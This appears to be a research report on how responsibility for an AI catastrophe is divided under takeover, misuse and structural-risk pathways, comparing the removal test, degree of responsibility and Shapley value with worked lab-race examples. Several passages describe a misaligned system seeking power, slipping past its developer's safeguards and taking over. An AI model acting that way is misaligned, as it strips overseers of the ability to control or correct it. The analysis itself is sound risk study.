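# How the choice of catastrophe pathway changes the apportionment of AI risk

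## Three pathways to catastrophe and what is being divided

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways, which researchers usually sort by cause. The threshold for a catastrophe varies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, reserves the term for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population. Apportioning a catastrophe means dividing responsibility for it, or for the danger of it, among the actors whose conduct makes it more likely: developers, users, firms that adopt AI, and governments. Each actor is called a contributor, and its fraction of the responsibility is its share, with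 all shares summing to one.

How responsibility for an AI catastrophe is divided seems to depend on how the catastrophe happens. If one laboratory's system seizes control and nobody can take it back, most people would hold that laboratory responsible. If thousands of attackers use a dozen companies' models, or if competition erodes human control over several decades, holding one party responsible is not enough. Testing that intuition requires careful definitions of the pathways and of "responsibility", which covers at least four different things.

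### Takeover, misuse and structural risk

In a takeover, a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) gains power that people cannot take back. The nearest term in common use is "loss of control", which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This term is broader than takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes both cases where AI systems actively undermine control measures and cases where people passively cede control. If people gradually hand over decisions because machines are faster and cheaper, control can be lost without any system seizing it, and the causes lie with everyone who handed decisions over. A single probability for "loss of control"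 can therefore combine a pathway traceable to one developer with a pathway traceable to thousands of organizations. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids this problem by modelling sudden and gradual loss of control separately.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds the condition that the user acts against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets a model's help to attack critical infrastructure. This condition suits a company deciding which safeguards to build, but it is too narrow for apportionment because it excludes cases where the developer is also the culprit, such as a state that builds an AI weapon for its own use. Grey and Segerie count nation states and corporations among the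 possible misusers, and that broader definition is more useful for dividing responsibility.

Structural risk arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single decisive act or failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to the then-standard division of AI dangers into misuse and accidents because both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and so helped cause a war that few of them wanted, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

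Someone thinking about misuse or accidents looks for the one agent whose different behaviour would have substantially reduced the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view instead assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay much the same if any one agent acted differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how steep the slope was than what set the snow moving.

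Shah and colleagues later made this a category of harm. They define structural harms as those that arise from dynamics among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. This makes dispersed responsibility partly true by definition, because if correcting one laboratory would have averted a disaster, that disaster does not count as structural. It is still unclear how many real routes to catastrophe meet the definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a weaker claim, treating structure as a way of looking at any harm, including harms that at first seem to be plain accidents. On their view, structural causes can also contribute to a takeover or a wave of misuse.

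The pathways overlap in practice. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). They also say that their areas do not cover every risk. Their fourth area is mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realizing it, but they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm of that sort much less likely. Experts also define the pathways differently, which affects the probabilities they give.

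### Whose actions, and how sudden

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts AI risks directly by accountability. It uses a fault tree, a method from safety engineering that starts with the event to avoid and branches on one condition after another until it covers every possibility. The tree branches on whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately, and it ends in six types of risk.

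One type is diffusion of responsibility, where no single institution is mainly responsible for creating the technology. A real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. A fictional example, the Production Web, describes automated companies that humans gradually lose control of. The other five types begin with identifiable creators and vary by what those creators intended. The technology may have a bigger impact than they expected, or a worse one. They may be wilfully indifferent to its side effects, or criminals or states may turn it into a weapon.

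These types map only roughly onto the three pathways. Diffusion of responsibility matches structural risk, and the two weaponization types match misuse. Takeover has no type of its own, since a laboratory whose system escapes may have underestimated the system's reach, sincerely thought it beneficial, or kept making money from it despite warnings from its own staff. The chain of events could be nearly identical in all three cases and the blame very different. Mass misuse is also hard to classify, because attackers who can choose among a dozen developers' models are criminals using a technology that no single institution created. The classification helps an investigator decide which facts to look for, but not how much responsibility each party bears. Critch and Russell conclude only that there may be no single party who is mainly to blame.

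Pathways also differ in speed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system whose influence spreads everywhere at once. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that worsen one another and weaken society's resilience, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

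Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulation with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public debate, hackers can use masses of household devices in attacks, surveillance has weakened trust, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest follows, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The accumulation hypothesis implies that a sturdier society would have recovered from the attack. Counting the earlier damage therefore assigns much of the responsibility to firms and governments that never meant any harm, whereas looking only at the final step assigns all of it to the attackers. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to model the feedback or recognize a critical threshold, so it shows how accumulation could lead to catastrophe but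 not that this is likely.

Whether a catastrophe is decisive or accumulative does not determine how many actors are responsible for it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a case that is both structural and sudden. AI that improves the tracking of submarines and missiles could make nuclear states doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike. That doubt could push even defensively minded governments to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might be over in a day, but no single actor would have caused the pressure that led to it.

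### Four things called responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsibility", described here in plain terms as causal contribution, blame, legal liability and the duty to prevent. The questions in the table paraphrase the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as reproduced in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military AI. The conditions come from Porter and colleagues.

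| Sense | Question | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | What made this happen? | The conduct was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome |
| Blame | Who must answer for this? | Causal contribution, control over the conduct, foreseeable consequences, and a failure to meet a moral duty or standard of care |
| Legal liability (in negligence) | Who is liable for this? | A legal duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope |
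| Duty to prevent | Whose job is it to act? | A role that carries the duty, and the practical means to fulfil it |

One accident shows how differently these kinds of responsibility can be divided. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The human safety driver was also negligent. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and, as Porter and colleagues point out, she alone carried criminal liability. But she was plainly only partly responsible for causing the death.

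Only some of these senses divide naturally into shares. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a yes-or-no question and deliberately set aside which cause mattered most. Dividing causation into fractions requires a further rule, and there are several competing ones. Duties do not need to sum to one, since a developer and a regulator can each have a full duty to stop the same dangerous release. Compensation does divide into shares, because it is a sum of money that somebody has to split.

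Takeover raises a separate difficulty because the AI system itself seizes control. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause, but they exclude it from blame and liability because no legal system recognizes one as a person and, in their view, it cannot choose to act otherwise and so is not a moral agent. Blame and liability must then fall on people and institutions. The habit of holding the laboratory responsible depends on this premise. Someone who thought an advanced system could be a moral agent could also assign the system a share.

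### A share of a risk and a share of an outcome

Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 0.1% chance of losing control of an AI system in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is just under 1%, and beforehand each laboratory accounts for a tenth of that risk. If one laboratory's system then takes over, that laboratory caused the outcome and the other nine did not, although all ten took the same risk. A laboratory's share of the risk is therefore different from its share of the outcome, and anyone who switches between the two can make responsibility look concentrated or dispersed as they choose.

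In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) formalize the distinction by modeling events as a game in which some endings count as the bad event. A group of players has forward responsibility if its members, acting together, could guarantee that the event never happens, and no smaller part of the group could do so. Backward responsibility concerns who could have averted the event from some point in a particular play that ended badly.

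Their running example has three players. Player 1 picks one of two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, a random coin toss replaces player 2, and player 3 sees the result before choosing. The bad event is a mismatch. Before the game starts, no player alone can rule out a mismatch, but players 1 and 3 together can, and so can players 2 and 3. Responsibility therefore lies with those two pairs at the start. If player 1 then picks mode B and player 3 fails to match the coin, player 3 alone is responsible for the mismatch. But after a mismatch in mode A, the same two pairs remain responsible and no individual is, at least on the version of the definition that takes account of what the players knew.

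*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) applies backward responsibility to the states a computing system passes through. In one of its two versions, only states that the actual run visited can receive any responsibility. If laboratories were treated the same way, the lucky nine would correspond to unvisited states and receive none.

Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. Porter and colleagues note that legal liability requires actual harm, so it applies only after the event, whereas a duty to prevent is useful only before it. After the worst catastrophes there may be no court left to divide anything, so shares of the risk are the only ones anybody can act on. Kasirzadeh lists four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A share of a risk is normally a share of the probability,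 but when pathways differ greatly in how many people they would kill, it is better to divide the product of probability and harm.

### What existing research joins together

Published work mostly treats the parts of this question separately. Chin traces six catastrophic risks step by step from hazard to harm and matches features of those risks to safety measures, but does not divide responsibility among the actors along the way. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what is primarily responsible and note that responsibility becomes diffuse when harm emerges from whole social systems, but they offer no rule for dividing it. Baier and colleagues give a rule for dividing responsibility and apply it to examples involving coin games and stone-throwers. Legal scholars write about liability, usually for one kind of harm at a time.

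The survey by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to linking risks to responsibility. Over three rounds in late 2025, experts rated how responsible each of seven types of actor is for addressing each of 24 AI risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received the same ratings for most of them. The general public typically received 2 to 3.

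These experts held upstream actors responsible for malicious use much as they did for failures of the systems themselves, which is some evidence against the idea that the pathway changes everything. But each rating combines obligation, capability and causal influence in one number, so the ratings cannot show whether causal contribution varies more from risk to risk than duty does. Nor are the ratings shares of responsibility, since two actors can both score 5. The survey also treats all general-purpose developers as a single actor. When one laboratory's system fails and its rivals' systems do not, the division that matters most is between those developers, and the survey leaves it out.

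None of the sources used here contains measured shares for any pathway. The worked numbers, such as those for the ten laboratories above, illustrate how a rule behaves under stated assumptions and do not estimate any real company's share.

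## Rules for dividing one outcome among several causes

Law, computer science and game theory each have a rule for dividing an outcome among the people who caused it. The rules give different results even in very simple cases. Anyone who calls responsibility for a catastrophe concentrated or dispersed is relying on one of these rules, usually without saying which.

### The removal test

The removal test scores each contributor by how far the probability of the outcome would fall if that contributor had not acted and everyone else's conduct had stayed the same. Where chance plays no part, the score can only be 1 (the outcome would not have happened) or 0 (it would have happened anyway). Lawyers call this yes-or-no version the "but for" test, and Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* says the law largely relies on it.

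The test is useful for deciding whom to stop, because the score is exactly the risk that stopping them would remove. But it gives strange results when there are more causes than the outcome needs. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates this with an election in which eleven people vote and Mr B beats Mr G. If the vote is 6–5, any of the six could have reversed the result by switching sides, so each scores 1. If the vote is 11–0, no single switch would change the result, so all eleven score 0, even though Mr B won because they voted for him.

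### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's solution lets other facts change before testing whether the outcome depends on a contributor's act. Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that act. The outcome must still happen after those changes if the contributor acts. The contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), or 0 if no set of changes would make the act matter.

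In the 11–0 vote, five other people must switch before the count is 6–5 and each remaining vote for Mr B is decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0, and each of the six who voted for Mr B has a degree of 1. In a 1001–0 vote, the degree is 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0.

These numbers need not add up to 1. Six voters with 1 each sum to 6, and eleven voters with 1/6 each sum to 11/6. The measure captures redundancy, which is why Chockler and Halpern also recommend it to engineers. If each of three components has a degree of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two.

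The degree of responsibility deliberately leaves out what people intended and what else they could have done. In Chockler and Halpern's example, President Truman was certainly partly responsible, in this sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging his decision morally would also require considering the alternatives and their likely results. A contributor's beliefs count only in a second measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over all the situations the contributor thought possible before acting.

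### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced the third rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces together. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and credit each of them with the rise in the probability of the outcome at the moment they join. The credit depends on who has already joined, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take each contributor's average. With n contributors, this gives:

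value for i = the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the probability of the outcome if only the members of S act, and |S| is the number of members. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, discuss the properties that make this rule attractive:

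- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole amount to be divided, which is v for everyone minus v for nobody.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Additivity: if two independent games are combined, each contributor's value is the sum of the values from the separate games.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. Additivity is useful when nobody knows which pathway a catastrophe will take, because an analyst can calculate the values for each pathway separately and then add them, weighted by the probability of each pathway. In the election, the Shapley value gives each voter 1/11 after an 11–0 win and each winning voter 1/6 after a 6–5 win. The values sum to one in both cases.

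### Three contributors, four causal structures

Suppose A, B and C all act and a catastrophe follows. The table shows each rule's results for A, B and C, in that order, under four assumptions about how their acts combine.

| Causal structure | Removal test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Any one suffices | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
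| Any two suffice | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| The outcome needs all three | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the third row, any two contributors are enough to cause the catastrophe. If A drops out, B and C still cause it, so A's removal score is 0. If B had already dropped out, A's act would have been decisive. That is one change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The three contributors can join in six possible orders, and the second to join always completes the pair. A comes second in two of the six orders, so A's Shapley value is 2/6, or 1/3.

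A sufficiently detailed pathway determines the causal structure, and the structure and the rule together determine the shares. If only A matters, every rule gives the same result. People often assume this structure when they think about a takeover by one laboratory's system. In the other three rows, the choice of rule matters a lot. Depending on the rule, "dispersed responsibility" can mean that nobody is responsible, that each party is responsible for a third, or that each is fully responsible.

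Only the Shapley values always sum to one, as shares must. The other scores can be rescaled to do so, unless all three are zero. A weakness of the Shapley value is that it is the same in the last three rows, because symmetry and efficiency require equal shares whenever contributors are interchangeable, whatever the mechanism. Someone who knew only that A's share was 1/3 could not tell whether stopping A would prevent the catastrophe, as it would in the last row, or make no difference.

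The rules differ more when the causes play unequal roles. Suppose the outcome needs A together with either B or C. The removal test gives A 1 and the others 0. The degrees of responsibility are 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C, which rescale to shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley value gives A 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, because A completes the set of causes needed for the outcome in every order except the two in which A comes first.

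Baier and colleagues obtain the same division in their coin game. Player 3 belongs to both pairs that could rule out a mismatch, so has 2/3 of the forward responsibility, while the other two players have 1/6 each.

A contributor who influences others can also bear a larger share. In another of Baier and colleagues' examples, three people injured in a car accident each need first aid from a different bystander. Four bystanders arrive in turn, and only the first helps. If the other three would not have helped regardless of what anyone else did, each bears 1/3. If the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third's share rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth bear 1/6 each. A laboratory whose rivals copy its safety practices would be in the third bystander's position.

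### When the outcome is a matter of probability

The four structures are deterministic, but most AI risks are probabilistic. Mu and Najib extend the Shapley value to such cases. In their main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Each car might have failed to stop even if it had braked, with a probability of 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second.

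If neither car brakes, the chance of a crash is 1. If only the second car brakes, the chance is 0.6, and if only the first brakes, it is 0.2. If both brake, they crash only if both slide, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Counting the first car's failure to brake before the second's adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the risk, and counting it afterwards adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The first car's share is the average, 0.64. The same steps give the second car 0.24.

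The two values sum to 0.88, which is the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The remaining 0.12 is due to the ice alone. Dividing each value by 0.88 gives shares of about 73% and 27%. The removal test gives 0.8 and 0.4, which sum to more than the whole risk.

The car with better brakes bears more responsibility because it had more power to prevent the crash. By the same rule, a laboratory with strong safety techniques would bear a larger share than an equally reckless rival with weaker ones. That seems fair if the rival could not have done better, but perverse if it neglected its safety research, since the neglect would then reduce its share. The model can correct for this by treating the earlier neglect as a separate act.

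The results also depend on a baseline. Mu and Najib assume that everyone outside the group under consideration does whatever would make the bad outcome least likely. A comparison with ordinary industry practice would give different numbers. Estimates of marginal risk (the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline) depend on the same choice. Applying the rule in full also requires a probability for every possible group of contributors, and ten contributors form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. For AI catastrophes, nearly all of those probabilities would be guesses about situations that never occurred.

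### Choosing the causal model

People must decide what the causal structure was before they can apply a rule, and they may model it differently even if they agree on all the facts. Chockler and Halpern discuss a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If a model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, either throw suffices, and each thrower's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0.

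The higher figure for Suzy depends on counting a case where Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock misses. Billy's aim is perfect, so a modeller might exclude that case as unreasonable, and Suzy's degree would then fall back to 1/2.

Baier and colleagues reject the result that only Suzy is responsible. They replace the children with two assassins who shoot at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Physical details may determine which bullet lands first, but they would hold both assassins responsible. Chockler and Halpern's detailed model tracks the process that broke the bottle, whereas Baier and colleagues compare the choices open to each person.

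The same disagreement could arise over AI. If one laboratory's system seized control a week before a rival's would have, the two laboratories would share responsibility equally under the simple model, but the first would bear all of it under the detailed model.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the model as an advantage. Either lightning or a dropped match may be enough to start a forest fire, or the wood may be so wet that it takes both. Once people have written down the two models, they can argue about which one describes the forest, and they can inspect the wood to find out. This approach helps less with a catastrophe that has not happened, because the evidence may never show which model is right.

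### Does causation come in degrees?

The results above could be read as showing that one contributor was more of a cause than another. Some philosophers think that this makes no sense. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, a summary of the article *More of a Cause?* (2019), argues that there are at least two equally good ways to measure a contribution and no principled way to choose between them. One is how close the cause came to being sufficient for the effect, and the other is how close it came to being necessary.

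Sartorio gives the example of a dish made mostly of black beans, which any other beans could have replaced, and a little cilantro, which nothing could have replaced. There is no answer to which ingredient contributed more, all things considered, and Sartorio concludes that causal contribution only appears to come in degrees. The argument is directed at theorists of war who hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. If Sartorio is right, that defence fails and civilians' immunity must rest on something else. Nor could a minor supplier to an AI disaster defend itself by saying that it was only slightly a cause.

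Bernstein finds the same conflict in a pair of murders that correspond to two rows of the table. In both cases, two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same victim. In the first case, either bullet alone would have been enough to kill, while in the second the victim is so hardy that it takes both. Each assassin in the first case did enough to kill the victim, which suggests that they are more responsible than those in the second. But each assassin in the second case could have saved the victim by not firing, which suggests the opposite.

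Two more of Bernstein's examples support the second intuition. If a missile launch needs five soldiers to press their buttons, any one of them can prevent it by refusing. If a hundred assassins each press a button that would be enough on its own, many people feel that each is less responsible because there are so many of them. These are judgments about invented cases, and Bernstein does not choose between the two intuitions. The removal test and the degree of responsibility match the second. The Shapley value gives each assassin 1/2 in both of Bernstein's murders, so it does not distinguish between them.

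Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, thinks Sartorio's conclusion is too strong. Utilitarian and Kantian principles sometimes conflict about whether an act is right, but hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. Demirtas also argues that giving up degrees of causation would mean giving up comparisons that look sensible and affect how people respond to problems. For example, historians compare the causes of wars, and people ask which of two factories did more to pollute a river.

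In another of Demirtas's examples, a tank needs ten gallons of water. Suzy has seven, Timmy has three, and nobody else has any. Both contributions are necessary, yet it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more. The rules don't reflect this if the outcome is whether the tank is full, because the removal test then gives each of them 1 and the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If the outcome is the number of gallons, both rules give Suzy seven and Timmy three. The division depends on how the outcome is measured, so a catastrophe counted in deaths may divide quite differently from the same catastrophe treated as one event.

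Kaiserman takes a position between the two. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a comparison. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, neither surrounded it alone, and it would be odd to say that Alice surrounded it more, but she may have contributed more to the surrounding. Similarly, several events together make up a single causing of an outcome. Each event either is or is not a cause, but some may contribute more to the causing than others. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) concludes from this that defendants should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it.

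Baron and colleagues reject both this view and the simpler one, using their own paper as a test case. Suppose one author had the idea without which the paper might not exist but did almost no work, another put in the most hours on replaceable tasks, and a third wrote most of the words. If someone asks who contributed more, the sensible reply is "More what?" Ideas, hours and words are all real quantities, and calling one of them the degree of causation adds no information and obscures the other two.

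Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) reply in *Degrees of Token Causality* that degrees of causation can exist and be useful without a unique way of measuring them. "Token" causality concerns the causes of particular events, such as one plane crash, rather than of plane crashes in general. Much of their evidence comes from psychology. In experiments with a cooking contest where one high score was enough for a team to win, participants gave each of three successful team members less causal credit than they gave a member who was the only one to succeed. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure closely predicted such ratings.

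Baron and colleagues suggested that people may give middling ratings only because they are unsure whether something was a cause. Illari and colleagues answer with an experiment in which some participants were completely confident that a factor was a weak cause. This is good evidence that people think about causes in degrees. It does not show that causation itself has degrees, and Illari and colleagues say they take no position on the metaphysics.

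The two sides are closer on moral responsibility than on causation. Illari and colleagues agree with the sceptics that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Demirtas defends degrees of causation but treats their link to moral responsibility as a separate thesis that one can reject. If ten teenagers each push as hard as they can to free a trapped climber, and all ten are needed, the strongest may contribute the most force without deserving the most praise.

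Bernstein accepts that responsibility should be proportionate to causal contribution but doubts that any leading theory of causation can measure the relevant contribution. In one of Bernstein's cases, a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for testing, and a politician then breaks into the control system and presses the launch button. The scientist is the greater cause according to theories that measure the energy transferred and a theory based on how finely the launch depends on each person's act. Causal models can rank the politician higher, but Bernstein objects that they do so because the modeller has built moral judgments into the variables. The objection also applies to Chockler and Halpern's measure, which relies on such models.

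### What survives if the sceptics are right

Responsibility can be divided even if causation does not come in degrees. Baron and colleagues recommend justifying a larger share directly by whatever feature was supposed to make one act more of a cause than another. Where the harm has parts, each contributor's share can be based on how much of it they caused. If one person's waste accounts for nearly all the pollution in a lake and another's for a single drop, the first is more culpable because they caused more pollution.

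Some harms can't be divided into amounts that each party caused, and even when they can, the amount is not always what matters most. Baron and colleagues describe a bankruptcy in which a mildly careless director lost the company a million dollars and an outrageously negligent one lost it a hundred thousand. A court concerned with negligence could hold the second director more responsible. The irreversible loss of human control over AI would be hard to divide into shares caused by each firm, so negligence, or how necessary each firm's conduct was to the outcome, might be a better basis for apportioning responsibility.

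The three rules are likewise still useful, as measures of different things. A regulator choosing which laboratory to pause needs the removal test, because a share of 1/3 doesn't show whether a pause would help. A safety engineer can use the degree of responsibility to find out how many safeguards would have to fail before one of them became critical. A fund that has to split a compensation bill needs shares that sum to one, which the Shapley value provides. The sceptics' argument does rule out presenting any of these numbers as a contributor's true causal share, so anyone choosing a rule has to justify it by its purpose.

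## Takeover by the leading developer's misaligned system

A takeover could happen almost entirely inside one company. Engineers train a system by rewarding it for good results, and the system learns to pursue something other than what they intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals may learn to seek them, and a system more capable than people may succeed. The company then runs the system on its own computers to test it or to speed up research, perhaps with fewer safeguards than a public product would have. If the system gets past those safeguards, the company loses control of it before releasing it to any customers.

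Public release brings in more contributors. Firms connect the system to their accounts and machines, cloud companies host it, and each connection gives it more access and resources. But few of these firms could discover that the system's goals were wrong, and none of them wants a takeover. There is also no malicious user to share the blame. The developer chose the training method, ran the tests and decided that the results were good enough. It clearly meets two of the conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues list, causal contribution and control, and it also meets foreseeability if its tests gave any warning.

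This argument for holding one developer responsible does not account for rivals, who may have pushed the developer to hurry or been ready to take its place.

### A leader and a follower

In a hypothetical example, a leading laboratory, L, competes with a follower, F, and L's system has an 8% chance of taking over. If F's systems are too weak to take over and F has no influence on L, any apportionment rule assigns all 8 percentage points of risk to L.

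Now suppose that F would have taken the lead if L had never existed, and would have run a 6% risk. L adds 8 points if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. F adds 6 points if it joins first and none if it joins second, so its value is 3. The rule splits equally the 6 points that would exist with either laboratory in the lead, and assigns the other 2 to L. The removal test assigns L only those 2 points, because the risk would still be 6% without L.

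F could also add to the risk by making L hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an actor in a race has to trade some safety for speed. Suppose L alone would create a 5% risk and F alone none, but competition from F leads L to cut its testing short, which raises the total to 8%. The extra 3 percentage points arise only when both laboratories are present, so the Shapley value splits them equally, assigning 6.5 points to L and 1.5 to F.

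Governments can add to the same pressure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the AI Action Plan, in which the US government calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. If official encouragement accounted for 1 of the 3 extra points and F's competition for the other 2, L would still bear 6.5 points, while F would bear 1 and the government 0.5.

The table shows these cases and two more, explained further below, in which F's own system could take over.

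| Case | Risk with L alone | Risk with F alone | Risk with both | Removal test (L, F) | Shapley value (L, F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F is irrelevant | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| F would replace L | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2, 0 | 5, 3 |
| F's competition makes L hurry | 5 | 0 | 8 | 8, 3 | 6.5, 1.5 |
| Independent risks | 8 | 2 | 9.84 | 7.84, 1.84 | 7.92, 1.92 |
| The same flaw in both systems | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6, 0 | 7, 1 |

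L bears most of the risk in every row under the Shapley value, but it is easy to find numbers for which it doesn't. A real rival would probably both make L hurry and be ready to replace it. If L alone would run a 5% risk, F alone 6%, and the two together 8%, the Shapley value gives L 3.5 points and F 4.5. F then bears more than half the responsibility for a risk that comes entirely from L's system. So even when one company's system is the one that takes over, how concentrated responsibility is also depends on how much the company's rivals affect the risk.

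### "Someone else would have done it"

L's executives could use the removal test to defend themselves. They might say that somebody was going to build this system, and that their decision to build it added only 2 points to a risk that would have been 6% anyway. If they think they are more careful than F, they could even claim to have lowered the risk. Suppose F would have run a 10% risk if it were in the lead. L's presence then lowers the risk by 2 points, so L's removal score is −2, but the Shapley value still assigns 3 points to L and 5 to F.

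If these numbers are right, the defence is a good answer to whether L should have stayed out, but a poor answer to who is responsible for the 8%. In the case where F would have run a 6% risk, L's removal score is 2 and F's is 0, which leaves 6 points assigned to nobody. Baier and colleagues' two assassins could each use the same defence, and few people would accept it from either.

The numbers themselves are also doubtful. The defence treats F's behaviour as fixed, when it may depend on what L does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive domain:

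- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else.
- National security depends on who that is.
- Some other actor is racing or likely to race.

They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible and think each side can influence whether the other races.

If there is only a one-in-three chance that F would take the lead and run its 6% risk, the expected risk without L is 2%. L's removal score then rises from 2 points to 6, and its Shapley value from 5 to 7. The people making the defence also have the most to gain from a high estimate of the chance that F would take the lead and run that risk.

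Both sides can excuse racing by saying that the other would have raced anyway. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of the racing view, two actors get 3 units of benefit each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, so the excuse is true for both, even though both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture of the incentives, partly because they think its supporters underestimate the dangers of racing even for the winner. If they are right, L had a selfish reason to slow down as well as a moral one, and F's plans are a weaker excuse for L. Agreements to slow down could also remove the excuse, though they raise problems of their own.

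Finally, the defence concerns causal contribution, but blame also depends on other conditions, such as whether L took reasonable care. If L ignored warnings from its own tests, it cannot show that it took reasonable care by arguing that F would probably have ignored similar warnings.

### Independent risks and shared flaws

F's system might also be able to take over by itself. Suppose L's system has an 8% chance of doing so, F's has a 2% chance, and the two chances are independent. The probability that at least one system takes over is 1 − (0.92 × 0.98), or 9.84%. This is slightly less than 10% because the 0.16% chance that both laboratories lose control is counted only once. The Shapley value subtracts half of this overlap from each laboratory's risk, leaving L with 7.92 percentage points and F with 1.92. Apportionment is easy in this case, since L bears about 80% of the risk, almost exactly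 in proportion to the separate risks. A regulator who stopped L would reduce the total risk by 7.84 percentage points.

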